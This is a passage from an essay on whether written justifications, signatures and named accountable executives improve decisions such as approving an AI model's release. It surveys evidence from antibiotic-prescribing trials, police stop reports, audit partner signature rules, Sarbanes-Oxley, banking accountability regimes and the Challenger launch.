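Approving the release benefits society when the total benefit $B$ exceeds the expected harm $p \times H$, where $H$ is the size of the harm. Let $B$ be 1,000. If $H$ is 30,000, the expected harm is 600, so the better records have led her to refuse a worthwhile release. If $H$ is 100,000, the expected harm is 2,000, and she was right to refuse. Her own calculation is the same in both cases because it includes neither $B$ nor $H$. Unless her penalty depends on the size of the harm or on how well she weighed it, better tracing just makes her more cautious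 about all risky releases.

A real approver could also look harder at the evidence or add a safeguard, which would lower $p$ and might let her approve a safer release. Or she could work on her excuse. If a well-written reason cuts her penalty from 20,000 to 5,000, her expected cost falls to 90 even with good records, and she approves after all, whether or not she has thought about the risk.

### When accountability makes people think harder

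In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on how people respond to having to justify themselves. They concluded that only a few kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement.

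The effect of having to justify a decision depends heavily on when people learn they must. In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, while those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Participants who learned this only after reading the evidence were as biased as those who never had to justify their verdict. An approval form may likewise come too late if an executive has already spent months championing the product.

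When people have to justify a decision they have already committed to, they tend to collect arguments for it. They also tend to move towards their audience's view if they know it, which takes less effort than working out the answer. In many of the experiments, the audience is a stranger whose opinions the participants can only guess. A manager who approves releases usually knows whether the chief executive wants the launch, so conformity is probably a bigger danger for her than for those participants.

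*Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study of staff from several advertising agencies, had similar results. They took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

Later reviewers have been no more positive about accountability in general. Hall (2015) lists studies that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance reviews. In an interview with the journalist Julie Beck, Tetlock said that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions", but not always for the better.

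### Judging the method or the result

A company can judge an approver on how she reached her decision (process accountability) or on how it turned out (outcome accountability). In most laboratory studies, judging the process worked better. For example, people judged on results put more money into failing projects, perhaps because stopping would have meant admitting a mistake.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, suspected that these studies were too short and too tidy. They ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They trained 1,850 people in forecasting and randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, or both equally.

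They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for the worst possible one. To calculate it, they squared the gap between the forecast and the result for each possible answer and added up the squares. Someone who gives 75 per cent to the answer that turns out to be right, and 25 per cent to the other, scores

$$(1 - 0.75)^2 + (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.125$$

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group. The group judged on accuracy did modestly better, scoring 0.277, compared with 0.297 for the mixed group and 0.330 for the group judged on method. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the right answer a probability of 63 per cent would score 0.277, and someone who always gave it 59 per cent would score 0.330.

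In a separate comparison, forecasters held accountable for accuracy scored 0.282, and those not held accountable for anything scored 0.411. This suggests that some kind of accountability helped, but the two groups were not well matched, according to the paper. The second group also got no feedback, which may explain part of the gap.

The result also depends on how the researchers defined a good method. Half of the process score came from measures of activity, such as how many links forecasters included and how many news stories they clicked on. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations. People who read explanations from the group judged on process improved their own forecasts more than people who read explanations from the group judged on accuracy. Someone who keeps approval records partly so that others can learn from them may therefore want to judge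 the process, even if accuracy falls slightly.

Outcome accountability also depends on having enough outcomes to judge, and the forecasters got a result about three times a month. Suppose a careful executive approves ten releases that each have a 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm, while a careless one approves ten that each have a 10 per cent chance. The careless executive still has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of getting through all ten without serious harm. A board that looked only at results might well praise both executives equally.

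### Doctors who had to write a reason

The strongest evidence from people at work concerns antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe for colds and other infections that the drugs don't cure. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to one or more of three interventions, or to none. The trial covered 248 clinicians and lasted 18 months.

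The intervention most like an approval record was "accountable justification". When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, the software asked her to type a reason, which anyone reading the patient's record could see. If she left the box empty, the software wrote that she had given no justification. She could avoid both the reason and the note by cancelling the order, but nothing stopped her from prescribing.

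| Group | Inappropriate prescribing before | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.0 points |
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 points |
| Effect net of control | | | 7.0 points |

Prescribing fell sharply in the control group because it was already in long-term decline, and probably also because those doctors had taken a course on the guidelines and knew they were in a study. USC was involved in the research, but its Schaeffer Center's press release, *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*, wrongly gives the full 18 points as the improvement over the control group.

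Seven points is still a large effect. If the justification group's rate had fallen only as much as the control group's, it would have ended at 12.2 per cent. It ended at 5.2 per cent, so the prompts prevented more than half of the inappropriate prescriptions that would otherwise have been written.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports on a smaller, earlier pilot in which the rate fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent across all participants. The researchers found no significant link between the justification prompts and that fall, though the pilot may have been too small to detect one.

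The researchers switched the prompts off after 18 months and tracked prescribing for another year. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent among doctors who had seen the prompts, and fell from 14.2 to 11.8 per cent in the control group. The gap shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. By contrast, doctors who had received monthly emails comparing them with the best performers still had a significantly lower rate than the control group.

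The doctors may have preferred cancelling an order to leaving an awkward note in the record. If writing reasons had taught them to think differently, the improvement should have lasted longer. Such a preference fits the approver model, in which a change in $q$ changes the decision but not anyone's beliefs about the risk.

A larger trial used similar prompts to discourage unnecessary tests. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 practices with 371 clinicians. When a doctor ordered a prostate cancer blood test for a man over 75, or a urine test for an older woman without a clear reason, an alert described the possible harms and asked for a justification. The software recorded the answer under the heading "Testing Justification". Compared with doctors who received only a short course, those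 who saw the alerts ordered 8.7 fewer prostate tests and 5.5 fewer urine tests a year for every 100 eligible patients.

The trial also had an alert about overtreating diabetes, which mentioned harms and targets but did not ask for a reason. Its effect was much smaller, at 1.4 per 100. The demand for a reason may explain the difference, but treating diabetes is also a different kind of decision from ordering a test. The researchers counted a urine test as unjustified if the record contained no relevant symptom, so some doctors may have lowered their count by recording symptoms more diligently rather than by ordering fewer tests. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that prostate testing rose again in the year after the alerts stopped, while urine testing stayed lower.

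The doctors in these trials made the same small decision repeatedly, and they had medical guidelines on which choice was usually wrong. No comparable guideline exists for whether to release a frontier model, and an executive with billions in revenue at stake will not cancel a launch to avoid writing a one-sentence justification. The trials are better evidence about the many small choices before a release, such as skipping a test or classing an incident as minor, where having to give a reason could change the decision.

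### Police stops in New York

In March 2013 the New York Police Department ordered its officers to write a full account of why they had stopped each suspect, for their superiors to read. The political scientist Jonathan Mummolo studied the effect in *Modern police tactics, police-citizen interactions, and the prospects for reform* (2018). He used an interrupted time series, which compares the trends before and after a change and looks for a sudden jump when it happens. His main measure was the hit rate, the share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime.

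The hit rate rose immediately. Officers told Mummolo that they took the order as a sign that managers were watching them more closely, and had become more conservative about whom they stopped. Princeton University's *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017) presents the study as evidence that rules and supervision can reform police behaviour.

The hit rate can rise even when officers find fewer weapons. Suppose they found 20 weapons in 1,000 stops, a hit rate of 2 per cent, and later found 12 in 300 stops, a hit rate of 4 per cent. They would have found eight fewer weapons and stopped 692 fewer people who weren't carrying one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed weapon does compared with a needless stop, which is the same comparison between $H$ and $B$ as in the model.

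A higher hit rate also does not show that officers reasoned better about each suspect. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, a study of police stops in 2020, found that hit rates generally rose when stops fell sharply around the start of the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Officers seem to drop their weakest stops first, whatever the reason for making fewer. The order was also not the only pressure on officers in 2013, since a federal trial over the legality of the stops opened in the same month.

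Officers may also have left some stops unrecorded. *Simulating Reform* (2026) questions official statistics in which stops fell from nearly 700,000 in 2011 to fewer than 10,000 by 2020. The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* cites a court-appointed monitor who found vast underreporting. If officers leave out the stops they would struggle to justify, the recorded hit rate rises without any noticeable change for people on the street. Developers could similarly avoid the full form by calling a release a test or a minor update, particularly if the form takes a long time to complete.

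Requiring a written reason would probably add less caution to a launch decision than it did in the police study. An officer who lets a doubtful suspect walk past loses little, and nobody is likely to find out. But when a company postpones a release, everyone involved knows, and a competitor may benefit.

### The signature at the top of the form

*Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) claimed that people are more honest if they sign a declaration before filling in a form rather than afterwards, supposedly because signing first reminds them of ethics before they have a chance to lie. The experiment was well known, and for most of the 2010s it seemed to show that even the position of a signature could change behaviour.

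In the first of the paper's three studies, 101 people solved puzzles for a dollar each and reported their own scores. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79 per cent exaggerated, compared with 37 per cent of those who signed at the top. The third study covered 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles, which looked like honesty because customers have a financial reason to report fewer. Governments began applying the finding to their own forms.

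The original researchers then joined others who had struggled to reproduce the original result. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 people. The last repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 participants, about twelve times as many as the original. None of the six found that signing first made people more honest.

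They also posted the old data and pointed out an oddity in the insurance study. Before anyone signed, the cars in one group had an average of 75,035 miles on the odometer, and those in the other had 59,693. With more than 13,000 customers, random assignment should almost never produce a gap that large.

In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*, which showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Among other signs, the file listed about as many customers with 40,000 miles driven as with 10,000, and almost none with more than 50,000. Three of the original researchers had already asked the journal to retract their paper, and it did so on 13 September.

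In 2021 the bloggers also found evidence that someone had tampered with the puzzle study. They shared it that autumn with Harvard Business School, where one of the original researchers worked, and published it in June 2023 in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023). Excel stores the order of a spreadsheet's calculations in a hidden file, which in this case indicated that someone had moved several participants' rows from one group to another by hand. The eight suspicious rows in the two signing groups all strongly favoured the original paper's claim.

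Even if the data had been genuine, they would have tested only where people should sign, whereas the rules for banks and device makers depend on whether signing matters at all. Kristal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about that. They mention two comparisons between signing at the bottom and not signing, neither of which found a difference. But one comes from the puzzle study with the tampered data, and the other from a dice-rolling study that divided 444 people among six groups, which is too small to settle much. Signing for a release also differs from signing for one's own mileage, because the signer is vouching for a judgement about an uncertain risk rather than a fact she knows.

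### Accountability and automated advice

Someone who approves an AI system may rely on software to test it or summarise the results. People often accept software's output without checking it, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when someone follows the software's advice despite better evidence against it.

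*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students performed simulated flying tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This suggests that a company should ask an approver whether she was right to trust her test results, because asking only whether she met the deadline gives her no more reason to check them.

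The finding did not clearly carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in similar scenarios and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. A later analysis found that pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Trained professionals may also act as though they will be questioned whether or not an experimenter says so, in which case a new form would add little for an experienced approver.

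Wilkins writes in a thesis on accountability in work with automated systems that there has been surprisingly little research on the subject. A trial planned in primary care may help. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes software that identifies patients at higher risk of an overdose and prompts doctors to give a written reason before they start those patients on opioids or prescribe a high dose. The trial has not yet reported results.

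In the opioid trial, a doctor has to justify overriding the software's warning but not following it. That should protect patients if the warnings are good, but it could worsen automation bias if they are poor, because agreeing with the software takes less effort and leaves nothing in the record for a colleague to question. Likewise, a company makes caution easier if it asks for a written reason only when someone overrides a failed test, and makes launching easier if it asks for one only when someone delays a launch.

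## What happened when firms had to name the person responsible

The doctors and police officers who had to write down their reasons made small decisions many times a week. A partner who approves a company's accounts, or an executive who answers for a bank's lending, makes fewer, larger decisions, more like the decision to release an AI system. Several countries have passed laws that require firms to name the person responsible for such decisions. Researchers can't assign a law at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which a law didn't cover some firms for reasons that had little to do with how careful they were, such as being based in another country.

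### British auditors who had to sign

Listed companies pay an accounting firm to audit their accounts. One of the firm's partners, the engagement partner, leads the audit and decides whether to approve the accounts. The client wants approval, and a mistake may stay hidden for years. British audit reports used to carry only the firm's name, but the Companies Act has required the partner to sign in their own name for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

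Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs that an auditor let managers distort the accounts. One common sign is large discretionary accruals. Accruals are adjustments to a company's profit that depend partly on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. Researchers use data on similar companies to predict how large these adjustments should be, and the discretionary part is whatever the prediction can't explain. A large unexplained amount in either direction may mean that managers shaped the profit figure, but it may also mean that the company had an unusual year.

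Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the rule with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. This design, called difference-in-differences, uses the same subtraction as the antibiotics trial:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{British after} - \text{British before}) - (\text{others after} - \text{others before})$$

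Discretionary accruals, which are unexplained accounting adjustments, fell by the equivalent of 4.1% of a company's assets relative to the comparison companies. For a company with assets of £100 million, that is £4.1 million. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a later study of the American rule, reports that British companies also became less likely to reach an earnings threshold. That is a good sign, because a small adjustment can turn a narrow miss into a success. Audit fees rose too, either because partners did more work or because their firms charged for the extra risk.

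Stock analysts depend on reliable accounts. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017) reports that more analysts followed British companies after the rule, relative to companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had already been signing for at least two years.

However, the rule took effect during a financial crisis, when auditors everywhere had reasons to be stricter. Foreign companies are a useful comparison only if the crisis affected their auditors in roughly the same way, but Britain's banks and economy had troubles of their own.

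### American auditors named on a form

In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, suggested a similar rule and stressed the psychological effect of "the act of signing itself". Accounting firms replied that partners already felt accountable and that fear of lawsuits would make audits more expensive. The board eventually adopted a weaker rule, under which the audit report still carries only the firm's signature. Since 31 January 2017, firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, which they may file up to 35 days after the report becomes public.

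In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) found that audits were better, quicker and more expensive in the first year under the rule than in the year before. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) also compared audits before and after the rule and found several signs of improvement. But they then added a comparison group of companies whose auditors the rule should not have affected.

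The first group was 167 companies from the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies. In 2016, they had named their audit partners in recordings or transcripts of annual meetings that were publicly available on their websites. If publicity makes partners careful, these partners should have been careful already. The second group was companies that had received their audit reports in the seven months before the rule took effect. The third was British companies, whose auditors had been signing their audit reports for years.

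| American companies compared with | Audit quality | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| The same companies a year earlier | Lower discretionary accruals and a lower predicted risk of misstatement, but more mistaken opinions on internal controls | Higher |
| Companies that had already named the partner | No significant difference on any of these three measures | About 4% higher |
| Companies audited shortly before the rule | No significant difference on any of the three | No significant difference |
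| British companies | No significant difference in accruals or misstatement risk | No significant difference |

Most of the apparent improvement was therefore probably a general trend. Cunningham and colleagues tried six more measures of quality and found a significant effect on only one. Companies reported bad news sooner after the rule. They also found some signs of lower accruals at companies with weak controls or a high risk of being sued. But they tested eleven characteristics of clients and auditors against several measures of quality, so a few positive results could easily have occurred by chance.

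A study can also miss an effect because its sample is too small, so Cunningham and colleagues reported how large an effect they could have missed. In the comparison with companies that had already named the partner, the 95 per cent confidence interval for discretionary accruals ran from −0.019 to 0.014. For a company with $100 million in assets, that is a range from a fall of $1.9 million to a rise of $1.4 million. Even the most favourable figure is less than half the British effect.

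### Why the results differ

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two explanations. American partners are named on a form that few people read, while British partners sign the report, which may feel more like giving one's word. American partners also had less room to improve, because they already faced private lawsuits and the PCAOB's inspections and penalties. British auditors were less likely to be sued, partly because Britain prohibited class actions.

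The Netherlands tests both explanations. Dutch partners had no tradition of signing until a law required their names on the audit report itself. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits with earlier ones and with British ones. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as no substantial change in quality. If signing the report were enough, Dutch audits should have improved. The threat of lawsuits doesn't explain the result either, because the Netherlands isn't known for as much litigation against auditors as the United States. The British improvement may have depended on something particular to Britain in 2009, so it would be unwise to expect as much from the next naming rule.

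Naming one person can also make her colleagues less careful. Partners in an accounting firm share its reputation, so each has a reason to check the others' work. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* argues that when the public can blame a particular partner, the others have less to lose from her mistakes and may stop checking. Because the named partner also tries harder, the overall effect is uncertain. The paper suggests that higher fees could restore the incentive to check, and notes that fees and quality rose together in Britain. An AI company that names one approver could have the same problem if her fellow executives decide that the release is now her responsibility alone.

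Naming the person responsible also works only if someone sees the name and uses it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early research found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB published the forms. Investors may have learned nothing new from the forms, or may not have looked at them. A partner who expected nobody to look had little reason to change how she worked.

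### Chief executives who certify the accounts

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify its accounts personally, and an executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can face criminal charges. Before the law, a chief executive could more plausibly blame the accountants.

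In *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2010), Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter compared American listed companies with foreign ones that the law did not cover. After 2002, the American companies took significantly less risk on several measures. The size of the difference varied with company size, board structure, and spending on research and development.

It is hard to tell how much of this decline came from the certificates. The same law gave independent directors a larger role, required companies to report on their internal controls (section 404) and created the PCAOB. American companies were also recovering from the collapse of technology shares, and their directors had just seen prosecutors pursue executives at other firms. The link with board structure suggests that the rules on directors may have mattered, since every company had to provide a certificate regardless of its board. *The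 chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, a published discussion of the paper, praises the analysis as careful but advises caution in interpreting it and similar studies.

*Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* makes the stronger criticism that earlier studies could not separate the law's effects from those of other events at the time. The government phased in section 404, so the paper compares small companies that had to comply with others that could wait. Those that had to comply did not reduce their investment or other risk-taking relative to the others. Compliance should have been hardest for small companies, so this is good evidence that the section did not discourage firms from taking risks. But executives in both groups were already signing certificates under section 302, so the comparison can't show what effect the certificates had. There is also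 no obvious group of similar American companies whose executives did not have to sign.

Even a reliable estimate of the fall in risk-taking would not show whether the fall was good, because none of these studies measures both the benefits and harms of the projects companies dropped.

### What bankers say about their own regimes

The British and Australian regimes, which make named executives responsible for areas of a bank, are closer to what many people want for AI. Most of the evidence about these regimes comes from bankers' own accounts.

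*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 Australian organisations. It concluded that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable, which led them to manage risk more diligently. In *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021), interviewees said that problems got resolved, that senior managers consulted risk and compliance staff more often, and that committees were less prone to groupthink because members knew that individuals would answer for the result. The most common complaint was the work of documenting that they had taken reasonable steps.

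The 41 people were executives in risk, compliance and assurance, according to slides from a conference talk (Macquarie University's *Risk Governance*), and 18 of them were themselves accountable under the law. A compliance manager whose advice has begun to count is well placed to notice the change, but she also has a reason to welcome it, so the panel was not neutral. In Risk Coalition's *Accountability and risk governance* (2020), Sheedy writes that executives registered under the regime felt the most accountable. That would be better evidence that registration had an effect if they had felt less accountable beforehand. Banks register their most senior people, who may always have felt more accountable than their subordinates.

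Canestrari-Soh also points out that Australian banks had a series of scandals at about the same time. When a money-laundering scandal broke at Westpac in late 2019, other banks reviewed their own controls and spent more on them. He thinks the regime amplified this response because executives could see what might happen to them, but the interviews can't separate the regime's effect from that of the scandals.

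Britain has more surveys, but they are no better. *SMCR evolution and reform*, published in 2019 by the banks' trade association, UK Finance, drew on almost 60 senior managers and more than 25 institutions. It concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk and that culture and behaviour had undergone "a meaningful and tangible change". It found less evidence of change among staff who were not senior managers. Some respondents complained that the regime made firms concentrate on recording decisions instead of on their wider culture. Neil Williams of the law firm Rahman Ravelli warned against drawing major conclusions from the report.

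He was right to be wary, because a trade association benefits if the public believes that banks have reformed and if the government believes that the rules are burdensome, and the report contained both messages. The PRA then surveyed firms for its own review, the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95 per cent of 120 firms reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, writing for a professional body in finance, notes that the sample was less than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulated. A larger problem is that the firms were answering their own supervisor, and a bank that said the regime had changed nothing would have risked further scrutiny.

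The enforcement figures are harder to influence, but people interpret them in opposite ways. *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (MoneyAge) reports that the FCA had opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine under the regime by September 2020. There were about 7,850 approved senior managers, and over a similar period firms notified the PRA 16 times that one had broken the conduct rules (Simmons & Simmons, *PRA Report*). The figures could be this low because senior managers behaved well, or because firms rarely reported breaches and regulators rarely looked for them.

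Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, leaned towards the second reading. After examining the regime's design and use, she concluded that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were limiting a promising idea. About two months later, in *Reforming Bank Culture* (2023), she added that the only person fined so far was the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower, and that his fine was a fraction of his annual pay. But she allowed that the lack of cases might mean the regime was preventing misconduct. She and Alan Brener interviewed senior people in the industry, who were split on the question. Their paper, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concludes that the lack of enforcement matters little except for the signal it sends.

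None of these evaluations compares losses, failures or misconduct at banks covered by a regime with those at similar banks outside it. APRA's *Implementation of the Banking Executive Accountability Regime*, the Australian regulator's review, covers how large banks put the rules into practice. Australia's smaller banks joined a year after the four largest, which might have allowed a comparison, but a royal commission was investigating misconduct in the industry during that year, and the largest banks received much of the attention. In Britain, most other financial firms joined in December 2019, more than three years after the banks, but firms such as fund managers are not closely comparable to banks, and the pandemic began within weeks.

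### When people become too careful

Several interviewees in *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) said the regime had made decisions more conscientious and records clearer. Others described managers who "lawyer up", avoid risk and work with a "cover your back" mentality. Banks were supposed to become more cautious after 2008, so some of this may be intended. Caution becomes harmful when a manager turns down something worthwhile because only approving it could hurt her.

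Loan officers at India's state-owned banks had unusually strong reasons to worry about being blamed for their decisions. They count as public servants, so a loan that goes bad can lead to a corruption inquiry. *Banking Reform in India* (2004), by Abhijit Banerjee, Shawn Cole and Esther Duflo, reports that after investigators brought a case against someone at a bank, that bank's lending fell by a few per cent and stayed lower for a year or more. Officers also tended to renew a company's credit limit at the previous year's amount, even if the business had grown. Repeating a predecessor's decision was easy to defend, but it left growing companies short of credit.

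Surgeons have reacted to published results in a similar way. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on deaths after heart bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, before and after the change. Surgeons shifted towards operating on healthier patients. Patients and hospitals became better matched, but overall the report cards led to higher spending and worse health, especially for the sickest patients. The states had adjusted the death rates for how ill each patient was, but surgeons could still see risks that the formula missed and turn away patients who had them.

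Defenders of accountability reply that these people feared being judged on outcomes, and would not be afraid if they were judged on how they made their decisions. The example of bypass surgery supports this argument. When a very sick patient died, the death went on the surgeon's record even if she had done everything right, whereas a review of her methods might have cleared her.

The Indian banks fit the argument less well. They had detailed rules on how much to lend, and an officer under investigation could point to the rules he had followed. This didn't make officers bolder, because the rules gave them a safe option, which was to change as little as possible. The British regime also judges process, since a senior manager is at fault only if she failed to take reasonable steps, but Hickman and Brener still heard about defensive managers.

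This may be because inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong. Even investigators who care only about process rarely examine a sound loan that an officer refused, so someone who says no can expect to be left alone. To remove this advantage, an organisation could pick decisions at random, including refusals, and review the reasoning behind them before anyone knew how they had turned out. A reviewer at an AI company might then ask why an executive had delayed a harmless update for three months, as well as why she had approved a risky one.

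In Australia, Canestrari-Soh found little evidence of excessive fear or stress, or of trouble recruiting executives. Hickman and Brener found a smaller effect on British recruitment than they had expected, and their interviewees did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money". Naming people can evidently make them too cautious, but it doesn't always do so. Excess caution was clearest where a bad outcome could lead to a criminal inquiry or a death recorded in published figures.

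### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Nearly all the effects researchers have found point towards more care or less risk, but their size depends heavily on who measures them and how. Bankers describe a large change. Before-and-after studies of auditors find a moderate one, which mostly disappears when researchers add American companies as a comparison. The British signature rule is the main exception, but it is hard to rely on because Dutch research did not find the same effect. Someone designing an AI approval record could reasonably expect a small average improvement from the name alone, perhaps with higher costs, such as the 4 per cent rise in audit fees in one of the American comparisons.

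Researchers know less about how long the effect lasts. The main British and American audit studies each compare one year before the rule with one year after. Liu (2017) followed British companies until 2014 and found that analysts' forecasts were still more accurate than before the signature rule, but forecast accuracy depends on much besides audits. Canestrari-Soh suspected that the Australian effect might fade as people forgot the scandals. Kokkinis and Keller (2026), in *Organisational culture in UK finance at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 people, mostly senior managers in British finance, in 2022 and 2023. They found that the industry's old, much-criticised culture was still strong at least six years after the banking regime began, though they did not measure the regime's own effect.

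In the antibiotics trial, most of the benefit disappeared after researchers switched off the prompts. A naming law stays in force, so its effect is more likely to weaken as partners and executives get used to signing and hesitate less.

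## How approval becomes a formality

Some approvals are a formality from the start. The person who signs may know too little to judge the proposal or have no real power to refuse it. Sometimes her employer mainly wants a signature to show to someone else.

### Signing without power or information

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An approver often knows less about the options than the staff who prepared them. If she can't judge them herself and thinks her staff want roughly what she wants, it makes sense for her to accept their recommendation. She then has only formal authority, while her staff have real authority.

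Their model shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose the approver learns enough to choose for herself in a fraction $E$ of cases, and her staff learn enough in a fraction $e$. She follows them whenever they know enough and she doesn't, which happens in $(1-E)e$ of cases. If $E$ is 20 per cent and $e$ is 90 per cent, she decides 20 of every 100 cases herself and accepts her staff's choice in another 72. She signs all 92 approvals, but her staff decided 78 per cent of them.

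She may have little reason to learn more. Let $B$ be what she gains from the option she would have picked herself, and $\alpha$ the probability that her staff's favourite is just as good for her. Knowing enough to choose is then worth

$$(1 - e\alpha)B$$

more to her than relying on her staff. If $e$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.9, that is only 0.19$B$. If her staff know enough only half the time, it is 0.55$B$. So the more competent and trustworthy her staff seem, the less it pays her to check their work. This version of the model assumes that a poor choice merely gains her nothing. If a bad release could do serious harm and she would bear some of the cost, checking would be worth much more.

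The launch of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when the people with formal authority don't know what their subordinates know. In a conference call on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that freezing weather would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. The NASA managers who oversaw the boosters objected strongly. Thiokol's managers took a break from the call, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

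NASA asked Thiokol to put the new recommendation in writing and sign it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign. Joe Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed instead and faxed the page to NASA. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reproduced the fax in its investigation report. The fax predicted that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight, that they would be harder, and that more hot gas might get past the first seal. It called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. Some of these points appeared under the words "engineering assessment", but the fax left out the engineers' advice not to launch.

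The fax helped investigators establish what Thiokol's managers had known about the cold and who had vouched for the launch. It could not have prevented the disaster, because NASA's managers had asked for it to support a launch they already wanted. McDonald's refusal to sign didn't stop the launch either, since someone else could sign. The senior officials who gave the final approval did not know that the engineers had objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

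Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the rocket launch poll as a good example of the power to say no. Controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. But the poll only protects against doubts that reach someone in it, and Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers the night before the Challenger launch.

NASA and Thiokol had repeatedly found damaged O-rings after earlier flights and had formally accepted the damage as tolerable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the case for years, argued that each acceptance made the next one easier. If she is right, a better-informed official might still have approved the launch, because the file would have contained a long series of approvals for the same problem.

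An organisation can check for this kind of failure by tracing an objection, such as one a junior engineer raised last year, to see whether it reached the person who gave the final approval and whether anyone softened it on the way. It could also ask what would have happened if the signer had refused. If a colleague could simply have signed instead, the organisation should at least require the refusal to stay in the file that goes to the final decision-maker.

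### Procedures that exist for outsiders

Regulators, customers and investors expect organisations to have certain posts and procedures. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organisations adopt these to appear legitimate and then carry on working as before. Schools, for instance, took care over teachers' certificates but seldom inspected their teaching. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal structure from actual work "decoupling". They thought organisations had a reason to avoid close inspection, because it would expose the gap between the two.

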